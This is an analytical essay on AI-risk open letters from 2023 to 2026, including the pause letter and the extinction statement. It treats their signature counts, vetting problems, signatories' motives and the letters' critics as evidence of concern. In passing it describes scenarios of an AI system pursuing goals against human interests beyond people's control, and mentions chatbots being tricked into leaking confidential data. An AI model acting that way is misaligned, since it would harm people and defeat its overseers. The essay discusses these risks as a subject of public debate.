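# Open letters on AI risk, 2023 to 2025, as a measure of concern

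## What an open letter can and cannot show about concern

An open letter on AI risk is a short public text with a list of signatories that warns of harm from advanced AI and usually asks a government or an industry to act. A series of these letters began in March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable public language model. The best known are the March 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, the May 2023 statement on extinction risk, and the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence (AI that would far outperform people at essentially all cognitive tasks). In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies (those that train the most capable models of their day) published their own statement, Pacing the Frontier.

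Open letters that recur every year or two give some evidence of whether any widespread alarm in 2023 lasted. They show less than a reader might infer from the headline numbers, because whether someone signs depends on many things besides worry.

### Decay, reset and shift

Decay means that each new statement or jump in AI capability draws less concern than the one before. If concern decayed, later letters should launch with fewer signatories, lack some of the prominent names on earlier ones, and drop out of the news sooner, even though the models kept improving.

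Reset means that concern falls and then returns to its earlier level or higher. Showing a reset takes more evidence than showing decay, because it requires evidence of both the fall and the recovery. A very large letter in 2025 would not be a reset if concern had not fallen in 2024.

Shift means that concern stays about as strong but moves to other groups or other demands. The totals might hold steady while politicians and clergy replace computer scientists, or while requests for a ban replace requests for more research. Shift is the easiest of these patterns to claim after the fact, since some group will nearly always be more worried than before. The claim is persuasive only if the overall level held steady and the earlier signatories dropped out.

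Different groups can also change in different ways at the same time. Company executives might go quiet while the public grows more anxious, and a single total would hide both changes.

### What the count measures

A reader can learn four things from a letter: the number of signatories, their backgrounds, the media uptake (how much the press reported the letter, for how long and in what terms) and the strength of the demand. The number of signatories is the easiest to quote and probably the easiest to inflate. It can be a launch count, taken on the day the letter appears, or a cumulative count, displayed at some later date. A cumulative count reflects elapsed time as well as support, because older letters have had longer to collect signatures.

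Research on petitions gives some idea of what drives these totals. Yasseri, Hale and Margetts (2013), in *Modeling the rise in Internet-based petitions*, recorded the hourly totals of 19,789 petitions on the British government's website over 18 months. Half of them got a single signature. The few that did well did so at once: a petition that had 100,000 signatures after three months had collected, on average, 3,000 in its first ten hours. The researchers describe the growth with a simple formula:

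N(t+1) = N(t) × (1 + μ r(t))

Here N(t) is the number of signatures after t hours, μ is the pull of the particular petition, and r(t) is an outreach factor for the website as a whole, which fell to 0.1 percent after ten hours. Growth is multiplicative, so a petition that starts with a thousand names ends with a hundred times as many as one that starts with ten and has the same pull. Yasseri and colleagues conclude that signing takes so little effort that plenty of people are willing to do it, and that the organiser's main problem is reaching them in time. The comparison with open letters isn't exact, since the British site did not display signatories' names and a letter usually does, which makes signing a bigger commitment. But the comparison suggests that a signature count measures reach at least as much as worry.

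Organisers differ enormously in reach. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, organised both the pause letter and the 2025 superintelligence statement, and has a mailing list of more than 60,000. Its newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* asked subscribers to sign and share the statement and pointed them to a promotional video. Money also matters. *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026) announced up to $8 million of spending in favour of AI regulation generally. None of that was for a particular letter, but it may well make the audience more receptive to the next one. Online video creators with more than 300 million subscribers back Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, a 2026 pledge calling for a global slowdown, and its form takes under a minute to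 fill in. A huge total for that pledge would be stronger evidence of the creators' popularity than of public worry.

The Future of Life Institute (2016) verifies email addresses, filters out spam and duplicates, and has staff review the entries. These checks remove fake signatories, but they don't show how many real people saw the form and left without signing.

### Open lists and invited lists

Whether a list of signatories is open or invited matters more than its size. Anyone may join an open list, usually through a web form. An invited list consists of people the organisers approached or selected.

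Suppose organisers write to 1,000 chemists from a professional register, and 400 sign. At least 40 percent of those asked were willing to sign, and if the 1,000 were chosen at random, roughly the same should be true of the profession. Suppose another letter is posted on a website and collects 30,000 signatures. That would be 30 percent of the people who saw it if 100,000 did, but 0.1 percent if 30 million did. Nobody knows how many people saw it or how many of the signers were chemists, so the 400 signatures from the random sample are much better evidence of what chemists think.

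Real invited lists seldom reach this standard. Organisers have good reason to approach people they expect to agree, and little reason to publish how many refused. Even in the invented case, the 600 missing chemists are hard to interpret, since some will have disagreed and others will never have opened the message. Surveys have the same problem. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Bostrom and Müller (2025) reproduce the invitation they sent to the hundred most cited AI researchers before Bostrom's 2014 book on superintelligence. In it, they warned that the results would reflect researchers' actual views only "if we get nearly everybody to express their opinion."

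Most AI letters mix the two kinds. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reports that the Future of Life Institute personally collected signatures from hundreds of researchers and industry figures in the weeks before it published the pause letter, and that tens of thousands of other people signed afterwards.

Pacing the Frontier comes closer to the chemists' case, because only employees of certain companies could sign and outsiders can estimate how many employees there are. They can therefore estimate what share signed, which is not possible for a letter open to anyone. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a tally by Andrew Trask that compares the number of signatories with staff numbers from LinkedIn. By that tally, 9.8 percent of staff signed at Anthropic, 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google DeepMind. These figures are rough, because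 the staff totals presumably include many people in sales or administration, and the recruiting seems to have concentrated on senior people.

### Who signs, and what a signature commits them to

An open list of signatures can still provide some information about expert concern if the organisers publish the signatories' backgrounds. For the 2015 letter against autonomous weapons, a copy kept by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2015) gives a total of 20,171 signatories, of whom 2,981 were researchers in AI or robotics. Only about 15 percent came from the field, so quoting the total as the number of worried experts would have overstated it by a factor of nearly seven.

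Prominent names distort the picture in another way, because organisers choose which ones to advertise. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) highlighted signatories who were professors of pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. Their signatures show that the statement had some support in those fields, but not how common such views were there.

People may also sign a letter without agreeing with most of it. Struckman and Kupiec, then students at MIT, emailed 143 early signatories of the pause letter, heard from 37 and spoke with 21. Almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and few agreed with all or even most of the letter. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line" and signed anyway. The respondents shared a belief that AI development was moving too fast and a wish to get the attention of developers,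 regulators or the public. The sample is small, and people who answer such emails may be unusually keen to explain themselves. Still, the responses suggest treating a signature as support for the letter's general direction, and being careful about attributing particular sentences to particular signatories.

The risk of signing also varies from person to person. A retired professor risks very little, but an employee who signs a warning about the employer's main product may risk a promotion or a job, so the employee's signature is stronger evidence of worry. When akrolsmir (2026) copied that statement's list for *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July 2026, 267 of the 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, were anonymous, even though both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. Endorsement can also put pressure on employees to sign. Once the chief executive has signed, as Anthropic's did, they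 may find it more awkward to stay off the list than to join it. A rise in employee signatures between two letters could therefore come from greater worry or from an employer that is more supportive of signing.

### Demands and headlines

The strength of a letter's demand does not get around these problems, because drafters choose the demand with the list of signatories in mind. Asking for a ban takes more conviction than asking for research, but a series of ever stronger demands need not mean that concern is growing. thezvi describes the 2026 statement as saying as much as a letter can without losing the people who would sign it. The statement asks governments to prepare tools for slowing AI but does not ask anyone to slow down now. It uses the word "pacing" where earlier letters called for a pause, and it does not spell out the worst dangers. People who think extinction is likely can therefore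 sign it alongside people who merely like to have options.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that regards superintelligence as a mortal danger, objected that the phrase "emerging risks" lets the public think of today's security incidents while some signatories mean the end of humanity. thezvi agrees that the wording is ambiguous on purpose and thinks that was the right decision. The ambiguity may have been good politics, but it makes concern harder to measure because vague wording attracts more signatories. A longer list under a weaker demand therefore shows very little about whether concern has grown.

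Media uptake also depends on novelty. The petition researchers drew on an earlier study of Digg, a site for sharing news links, where the novelty of an item halved in about an hour. Novelty fades more slowly in newspapers, and a repeated warning is different from an ageing link, but an editor who gave a page to the first group of worried scientists has an obvious reason to give the next group less space. Coverage could therefore halve between two letters even if everyone involved stayed just as worried. Fame, by contrast, increases coverage. *Artificial intelligence and existential risk* (Nerlich, 2023) recounts that the Sunday Times reported the autonomous-weapons letter in August 2015 as a story about the physicist Stephen Hawking and more than 1,000 scientists signing it.

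Press totals also depend on the search terms. Nerlich searched the news database Nexis in June 2023 for "existential risk" together with AI and found over 2,000 English-language articles since 2005, with a marked rise from around 2017. The search would have missed an article about job losses or disinformation without that phrase, however worried its author was. The rise also began years before GPT-4, so GPT-4 can't explain its start.

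### Letters that change the concern they measure

Some letters are meant to create common knowledge as well as record opinion. A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on. Ten researchers in one department might all worry about advanced AI but stay silent because each supposes that the other nine would laugh. A published list of all ten names would contain no news about AI, but each researcher would learn that the others are worried too, and they could then talk to each other. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* notes that people find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and its stated aim is "to create common knowledge" of how many experts take them seriously.

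An open letter that makes worry about AI respectable can affect who signs the next one. People whose private views haven't changed may sign the second letter because worry is now respectable, and the longer list will look like growing alarm. A shorter list, in turn, need not mean that people are less worried. Once everybody knows that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, is worried, he has less reason to sign again. Signers also influence one another within a single letter. Yasseri and colleagues cite experiments in which people's willingness to sign a petition varied with what they learned about how many others had signed.

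Companies may also respond to an open letter. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry at the University of British Columbia, told Struckman and Kupiec that the pause letter "gives some cover to companies for being cautious". He thought companies had probably slowed down, but admitted that it was impossible to know.

### The letters before 2023

Collective statements about AI predate GPT-4. In January 2015 a letter called for more research on making AI "robust and beneficial". *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, reported that over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed by 11 January. A reprint later that year, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), put the total number of signatories at nearly 7,000. By 2026 the counter on the Future of Life Institute's *Research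 Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) stood at 11,251, although the text below it still read "over 8,000 people". Hinton signed, as did Yoshua Bengio (another leading neural-network researcher), the founders of DeepMind, Elon Musk and Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory. Hardly anyone in the field could have objected to the request, which helps to explain why so many different people signed.

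The autonomous-weapons letter followed in July 2015 and called for a ban on offensive weapons that operate "beyond meaningful human control". A day after the announcement, *Open letter on AI weapons* (Tegmark, 2015) reported signatures from over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 other people. The total on the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) later reached 34,378. More than a third of the signatures therefore came within about a day, much as the petition research would suggest, but the rest came in over a long period. A comparison that used only the final figure would overstate how many people signed in the summer of 2015.

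The third precedent, the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), is more a code of conduct than a warning. It grew out of a conference and contains 23 principles on matters from research funding to superintelligence, which under the principles people should develop only "for the benefit of all humanity". The text gives 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,342 others as signatories, while the counter on the same page shows 5,720. The list was much shorter than the weapons letter's but had a far larger share of experts, with about a third of the signatories in the text's older count coming from the field.

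These three letters give a rough baseline for concern about the dangers of AI well before 2023. Thousands of people signed them, including several who would later run frontier AI companies. None of the letters asked developers to stop or slow the training of general AI systems.

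## The March 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) was the first prominent letter to ask developers to stop training general AI systems. The letter, about 600 words long, called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If the laboratories couldn't arrange one quickly, governments were to "step in and institute a moratorium".

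The letter asked for a pause only in training systems above a certain level of capability. Companies could keep selling their existing models, and research on smaller or more specialised systems could continue. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) describes the target as "a very small pool of actors". Institute staff wrote the letter in consultation with Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several nonprofits, and the other signatories saw it only when asked to sign. *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023), a notice from Mila, the Montreal research institute he founded, quotes Bengio conceding at the launch press conference that six months would not be enough, "but we have to start somewhere".

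During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would check. Any system that followed the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", the standard of proof in a criminal trial. The supporting footnote cites the OECD's AI principles, which set a much lower standard, that systems not pose an "unreasonable safety risk". A company might have met the OECD standard within six months, but it is hard to see how anyone could have met the letter's standard with models that, in the letter's words, not even their creators could understand. Read literally, the letter arguably asked for a pause far longer than six months.

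The letter also proposed measures for lawmakers to pursue alongside the pause, including new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks to identify AI-generated content, liability for harm and public funding for safety research.

The letter presents many of its reasons as questions, such as whether people should let machines flood the news with propaganda, automate all the jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", or risk losing control of civilisation. The word "extinction" does not appear. The letter also declares "That point is now" in response to OpenAI's statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and to limit the growth of computing power.

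### Two dates, and the release of GPT-4

OpenAI launched GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, according to *AI Researchers, Executives Call for Pause on Training New Systems* (Hendrix, 2023). The institute's page says the letter was published eight days later, on 22 March, but the public saw it about a week after that. Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess* puts publication on the Tuesday, which was 28 March, and Fortune reported it early the next morning in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (Kahn, 2023). The institute had placed the text under embargo, which meant journalists would hold the story until an agreed time, and 22 March is probably the date of the embargoed version.

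The Future of Life Institute has since counted from the earlier date. Its newsletter *Our Pause Letter, Six Months Later* marked the half-year on 22 September 2023, and Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, marked the full year on 22 March 2024. The later date is the useful one for measuring concern, because the general public had not seen the letter before then and could hardly have signed it.

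It is unclear how far GPT-4 prompted the letter. Struckman and Kupiec say the institute was recruiting signatories for "weeks" before publication, and GPT-4 had been out for only two. Either the recruiters worked very fast or they started before the release, in which case GPT-4 supplied the threshold for a letter that was already planned. The race criticized in the letter took place over "recent months", which include the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the rush of rival products that followed.

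### False names and a frozen list

Someone shared the letter on social media before the embargo ended, and people began adding names that weren't theirs. Gorrell reported in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Bill Gates were both at the top of the list before the official launch. Altman's name was especially odd because he would have been asking his own company to stop. Anthony Aguirre, then the institute's vice-president, told Gorrell that both signatures were fake and that the institute had removed them and "tightened our vetting process". After the launch, Altman's name reappeared, as did the rapper Ja Rule's. Vice found that impostors had also signed as the Chinese president Xi Jinping and as Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist. Hendrix noticed an entry for John Wick, a film character, listed as a massage therapist.

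The Future of Life Institute's main remedy was to stop displaying new names. In a notice beneath the letter, which Gorrell reproduced, it said it was still collecting signatures but would not show them until its checks caught up, and that it had directly verified the names near the top. In its FAQs, the institute blamed the early leak and malicious entries. It says it now counts a signature as "verified" if it has contacted the signatory directly or the signatory has declared support in public. Other signatures go through only its routine checks.

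The forged signatures somewhat damaged trust. Several people working in AI told Gorrell that they "didn't trust any of it". But the known fakes were few and used famous names, which made them easy to spot, and they can't have changed the total by much. The freeze on new names had a larger effect on the numbers reporters saw.

### From 1,125 to 50,000 to 31,810

Silicon Republic's *1,100 signatories call for a pause in training 'giant AI systems'* (2023) counted 1,125 names on 29 March. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported more than 1,800 on 31 March, and Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* reported more than 2,000 on 1 April. Yet Vice's report on the launch already gave a figure of more than 30,000.

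These reports can all be right if they were counting different things. The low figures fit the names on display, which the freeze was holding down. The high one was presumably a tally of everyone who had submitted the form. The institute's FAQs, dated 31 March, point the same way. They claim over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors, which comes to some 3,300 people in two occupations, at a time when the public list showed about 1,800 people in all. (The institute went on updating that page, so the figures may be a little later than the date.)

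The letter's signature total seems to have shrunk. Struckman and Kupiec wrote that it had gathered "over 50,000 signatures" in under two months, which means by May 2023. In September the institute reported only "30,000+" in its newsletter, and Aguirre put the total at more than 30,000 the following March. By August 2026 the counter on the letter's page stood at 31,810.

Most likely, 50,000 was the number of forms submitted, and the institute's checks removed more than a third of them as duplicates, jokes or unconfirmed addresses. This is an inference from the notice about vetting, but it fits the rest of the sequence well. The students may instead have got the number wrong. Mass withdrawals could also explain the drop of 18,000, but withdrawals on that scale would have made the news.

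The letter's signature counter apparently stopped at 31,810, perhaps years ago. *FLI Open Letters*, the Future of Life Institute's index of its letters, showed that total in May 2026, and the letter's own page showed the same total three months later while still inviting visitors to sign. A working counter on a famous letter would probably have moved at least a little in that time. Since the total had passed 30,000 by September 2023, the letter can have gained at most about 1,800 accepted names after that.

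The best launch count for comparison with later letters is 1,125, though it understates the early response because it depended on how fast staff could check names. The best cumulative count is 31,810. The figure of 50,000 shouldn't be compared with another letter's checked total. The uncertainty also makes it hard to tell how quickly people signed. If 30,000 people had submitted the form in the first week and 50,000 by May, two-fifths of them did so after the first week, which is slower than the petition research would predict.

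### What the signatories told interviewers

Struckman and Kupiec wanted to know what the early signatories had meant by signing. They emailed the first hundred whose addresses were public, and then nearly every early signatory with a connection to MIT, because they expected messages from a fellow MIT address to reach the inbox. They asked each person for a half-hour interview and offered two online forms to people short of time. About a quarter of the 143 recipients contributed. The interviewees came from five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives.

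Few signatories had expected the pause to happen, and Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that any had. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a research director at Northeastern University, thought that both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, but he signed because the prominent names gave the letter "a potential for public impact". One anonymous signatory hadn't read the whole text. Some did like the idea of a pause, including Peter Reiner, who called stepping back "a particularly wise decision". Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in Johannesburg, said that nobody agrees with everything in such a document, but "on average the sentiment is aligned with what I believe".

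The students report that a large majority of respondents also did not, as one of them put it, "envision the apocalyptic scenario that some parts of the document warn about". Moshe Vardi told the students that "Doomsday is not upon us" and that the task was to deal with present dangers. A few did envision such a scenario, including James Koppel, a software researcher who worried most about existential risk (human extinction or permanent ruin) and said he would do a lot to get one more person to take AI risks seriously.

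They described varied, mostly near-term dangers, including convincing falsehoods, emotional attachment to chatbots, job losses and the concentration of power. Rosman worried about criminals cloning a voice to fake a kidnapping. Phillip Isola, an MIT computer scientist, was most afraid of countries adapting these models for war. Several complained more about professional standards than about any particular harm. Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by reward), pointed out that a civil engineer with a new way to build a bridge doesn't just build one and let the public try it.

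Their hopes for the letter also differed. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, had regulators in mind and said, "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will". Joe Kwon, who worked on making models behave predictably, said he would be happy if the letter drew public attention to the risks, even if the moratorium failed.

The study has serious limits beyond its small, self-selected sample. It is a paper for an MIT course, was not peer reviewed, and is based on a survey that ran for about three weeks. By design, it overrepresents MIT, where the institute's president, Max Tegmark, teaches. The interviewees also approved what the students wrote about them, which guards against misquotation but may have tempered some of the opinions.

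It is harder to say which way the sample leans. Many of these people signed early because the institute had approached them, probably expecting them to be sympathetic. If few of even this group feared an apocalypse, perhaps few of the others did. But the institute was recruiting for expertise and reputation, while the tens of thousands who came later had read an alarming letter and sought out the form to sign it. They may well have been more frightened than the early signatories, but the study has no evidence about them.

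Even so, the interviews show that signing the letter did not necessarily mean fearing extinction, so 31,810 is at best an upper limit on how many signatories had that fear. People who didn't sign may also have been worried. Altman complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", but he signed the extinction statement two months after the letter (Fortune, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, 2023).

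### The case against the letter

Some of the letter's harshest critics were also alarmed about AI. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor replied almost at once in AI Snake Oil with *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They agreed that misinformation, safety and the effect on work were among the main risks of AI, but complained that the letter had chosen a speculative version of each and ignored the version that was already hurting people.

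On misinformation, they argued that getting people to see propaganda was harder than writing it, and that the likelier harm came from people trusting chatbots too much. The technology site CNET, for example, had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial advice articles and later found errors in 41 of them. On work, they expected AI to shift power from workers to companies rather than eliminate all jobs. Image generators used artists' work without payment, and people who filtered toxic material for ChatGPT earned less than two dollars an hour. A pause on new training would not help either group. On safety, they worried about attackers tricking chatbots into leaking confidential data, which was possible with existing models.

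Kapoor and Narayanan also called the letter "criti-hype", criticism that exaggerates the power of the thing it criticises and so helps the people selling it. The letter had cited OpenAI's own paper as evidence that AI was becoming "human-competitive at general tasks". They replied that a high score on an exam designed for people is weak evidence of usefulness in practice.

Their last argument was about feasibility. Governments had contained nuclear weapons and human cloning, but language models were far cheaper to build, the know-how was already widespread, and a compressed model in the same class as GPT-3 could run on a 2020 laptop. The critics preferred to regulate AI through product safety and consumer protection. The feasibility argument is good against trying to recall models that people already have, but weaker against the letter's demand, which concerned training runs that only a few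 companies could afford. If anything, the ease of copying a finished model is a reason to intervene before training. The argument does show that a six-month pause would have had little lasting effect unless longer-term measures followed, since the cost of catching up kept falling.

A more awkward objection for the organisers came from researchers whom the letter itself cited. Its first footnote cites *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper about the risks of ever larger language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. All four objected to the letter on 31 March. In a statement that Fox Business quotes at length, they supported some of the proposals, such as watermarking, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They thought the right target was the conduct of companies that were centralising power and exploiting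 people. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, the version on the site of DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, attributes the harms to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". In a passage that Axbom (2023) copied, the four said they were not surprised to see such a letter from a longtermist organisation, meaning one that gives great moral weight to the distant future, but were dismayed that so many computing professionals had signed it.

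They were blunter individually. Bender called most of the letter's questions "unhinged AI hype", according to Hendrix. Gebru, quoted by Vice, found it ironic to demand a pause on anything stronger than GPT-4 while ignoring the many concerns about GPT-4 itself. Mitchell told Reuters that it was unclear what would count as more powerful than GPT-4. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, another researcher whose work the letter cites, objected that AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence" to worsen the risk of nuclear war or climate change.

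The organisers answered most of these criticisms within days. Tegmark told Reuters that citing a paper meant only that the paper supported a particular sentence, and that both short-term and long-term risks deserved attention. The organisers replied "Absolutely not" in the FAQs to the charge that they didn't care about present harms, and listed discrimination, misinformation and damage to workers among the problems to address. In response to the charge of hype, the institute said it assumed that AI able to match people at almost any task was possible and might come sooner than many expected, but admitted that it could be wrong. For the threshold, it suggested measuring a system's power by the amount of computation in its training run.

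The reply about present harms doesn't fully answer the critics' main objection, which was that public attention is limited and the letter drew it to the wrong things. Neither side offered much evidence at the time on whether worry about distant dangers crowds out worry about nearer ones. Mitchell's point about the threshold was fair. Computation is a workable measure, but the institute named no amount, so a company that wanted to comply could not have known which projects to stop.

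Many of the signatories whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed had much the same worries as the critics, including the concentration of power and the spread of falsehoods. The two groups differed over whether a letter with this framing would help. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Hendrix that he supported a pause, including one on systems already in use, but didn't think the letter offered a plan for what came next. He is counted among those who didn't back the letter, although he wanted a broader pause than it asked for.

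### What became of the demand

No laboratory paused. Six months after the letter, the institute acknowledged in its newsletter that "a pause never materialized" and that competition between the companies had intensified. A year after the letter, Aguirre wrote that the companies had, if anything, sped up, with vast investments in the equipment to train larger models.

The organisers could point to more success with governments. In the week of the launch, the Center for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Policy asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases, and UNESCO called on governments to adopt its AI ethics framework. Aguirre recounts that over the following year President Biden ordered developers to share safety test results with the government, 28 countries signed a declaration on AI safety at a summit in Britain, and the European Parliament passed the EU's AI Act.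 It is hard to tell how much of this the letter caused. The institute says UNESCO used the letter to press its members. But the European law was already well under way, and Hendrix reported on 29 March that observers expected it to be finished that year.

Elon Musk, the best-known signatory, was meanwhile starting his own AI company. He had given the institute $10 million in 2015, and his foundation was still a major donor, so some people suspected that the letter was a way to hold back his competitors. Tegmark called the idea "hilarious" and told Reuters that Musk had no part in the drafting. But Fox Business' *Elon Musk launches new artificial intelligence company, X.AI* reported a Nevada company filing, dated 9 March 2023, that listed Musk as the sole director. The filing came five days before GPT-4's release and almost three weeks before the letter's. By mid-April, according to Dawn (2023),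 he had reportedly bought thousands of processors and hired engineers for an AI project at Twitter, which he owned.

Musk may have meant what he signed. A person can think a race is dangerous and still not want to lose it, and several of the interviewees said much the same about the companies they were trying to slow down. A pause would also have benefited Musk as a latecomer. When his lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in the spring of 2026, the company's lawyer William Savitt cross-examined him, according to PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial*. Savitt asked why Musk had not disclosed his new company when he signed, according to The Verge's live report, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*. Musk replied that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" and that hundreds of other people had signed it too.

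## The May 2023 statement on extinction risk

On 30 May 2023, two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco published a one-sentence warning that reducing the risk of AI causing human extinction "should be a global priority", in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. Unlike the much longer pause letter, the statement focused almost entirely on extinction.

### A warning without a demand

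The one-sentence statement proposes no policy, sets no deadline and doesn't name anyone who ought to act. It also doesn't explain how AI would cause extinction. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) sort the usual scenarios into two groups. In one, people cause the catastrophe through accident or malice, for instance by using a model to design a lethal virus. In the other, an AI system pursues goals that conflict with human interests and people can't stop it. The two require quite different precautions, and a signatory could have had either in mind.

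Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, explained these omissions to reporters. Roose (2023) reports in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* that Hendrycks wanted to unite experts who shared a general concern but disagreed about particular dangers or remedies. He thought that pushing "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. He told Fortune that in a longer statement "people might object to small details", and that he hoped this one would inspire others to think about policies.

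The reception of the pause letter supports his reasoning, since a one-sentence statement gives people much less to object to. Critics had attacked the letter's footnotes, threshold and rhetorical questions, and many of its own signatories disagreed with large parts of it.

But the sentence is vague even about how much priority AI should get. It ranks AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but a government can call all three a priority and spend little on any of them. A commenter in *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs top academics*, a forum thread about the launch, found the comparison not very reassuring because the world also neglects the other two risks.

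### From refusing to signing

Sam Altman is the best example of what dropping the demand for a pause achieved. He had criticised the pause letter for lacking technical nuance, but the 22-word statement had even less, as Fortune pointed out, so nuance can't explain why he signed it. He more likely signed because nobody was now asking OpenAI to stop anything.

Altman's signature in May is poor evidence that he had become more worried since March. Earlier in May he had told a Senate subcommittee that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong", and had asked for regulation, according to Roose. A tally of chief executives' signatures would show him absent in March and present in May, when the main thing that had changed was the text to be signed.

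Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed, along with other senior people at companies that had mostly stayed away from the pause letter. Geoffrey Hinton had a different reason for signing this statement but not the earlier letter. In March he still worked for Google and was holding back from criticising any company. He resigned in May so that he could speak freely.

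The statement also attracted at least one critic of the pause letter. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, who had objected in March to the letter's focus on human-level AI, was on the Center for AI Safety's list of signatories the day after the launch. The new statement did not conflict with that objection, so she could sign it without changing her mind.

Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the most famous names on the pause letter, did not sign the extinction statement. Commenters in the forum thread guessed that the organisers had avoided Musk because he was controversial, or hadn't reached him. If the organisers never asked him, his absence is not evidence about his views. Meta's leaders did not sign either, and the reason is easier to see for at least one of them, chief AI scientist Yann LeCun, who had publicly dismissed such warnings.

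### How the organisers gathered and checked the names

The Center for AI Safety's list on 31 May had 376 names, only 161 of them labelled "AI Scientists". About 103 of those were professors, consistent with the organisers' claim of more than 100 professors of AI. Nearly everyone else was listed under "Other Notable Figures", a category that included philosophers, physicists, the musician Grimes, a professor of art and Altman. Roose reported more than 350 signatories at the launch, but overstated their involvement in AI by describing them as executives, researchers and engineers working in the field.

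The labels are only a rough guide to expertise. On a later version of the Center for AI Safety's list, a director of marketing science at Meta is labeled an AI scientist, while James Mickens, a computer science professor at Harvard, isn't. Such errors occur in both directions and probably don't change the overall proportions much.

The organisers first showed the sentence to a few prominent researchers, including Hinton. It then reached several of the large AI companies, where some employees signed it. Anyone could fill in the web form, but the organisers published only the names they judged prominent enough, because they believed this would give the list more authority.

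The Center confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, according to its press release. This seems to have kept out false signatures like those on the March pause letter. Altman and Bill Gates, two of the people impostors had added to that letter, did sign the extinction statement, although Gates signed after the launch.

The Center for AI Safety lists the signatories but gives no running total, so the names have to be counted. The latest full count, from October 2024, was about 690 names, some 310 of them labeled as AI scientists. The share of scientists had risen only slightly, from 43 percent to 45 percent. By comparison, about 15 percent of the signatories of the 2015 weapons letter were AI or robotics researchers.

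More than half of those 690 people were on the list the day after the launch. This is much weaker evidence of a short-lived burst of interest than it would be for an ordinary open list, because the organisers' standard for publication also kept the total down. The best launch count for comparison with other statements is 376, or "more than 350" for the launch day itself.

### What 376 signatures can show

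The pause letter has 31,810 signatures, about 46 times the extinction statement's latest count. The statement is still better evidence of what experts think, mainly because readers can find out who its signatories are and what they know.

Hendrycks told Roose that there was "a very common misconception, even in the A.I. community" that only a handful of people held such fears. He called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private. The few hundred signatures were enough to disprove the claim that hardly anyone was worried. The signatories were also hard to dismiss as outsiders, since they included two of the three researchers who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on neural networks, and the two computer scientists who wrote the standard AI textbook.

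The statement is only one sentence long, which also makes each signature easier to interpret. Someone can sign a longer text while disagreeing with almost every line, as Moshe Vardi did with the pause letter.

The list can't show what share of experts agreed with the statement. The organisers have not said how many people they approached or how many refused, and the field has many thousands of researchers. The signatures of 161 AI scientists are consistent with either broad agreement or broad indifference among the rest.

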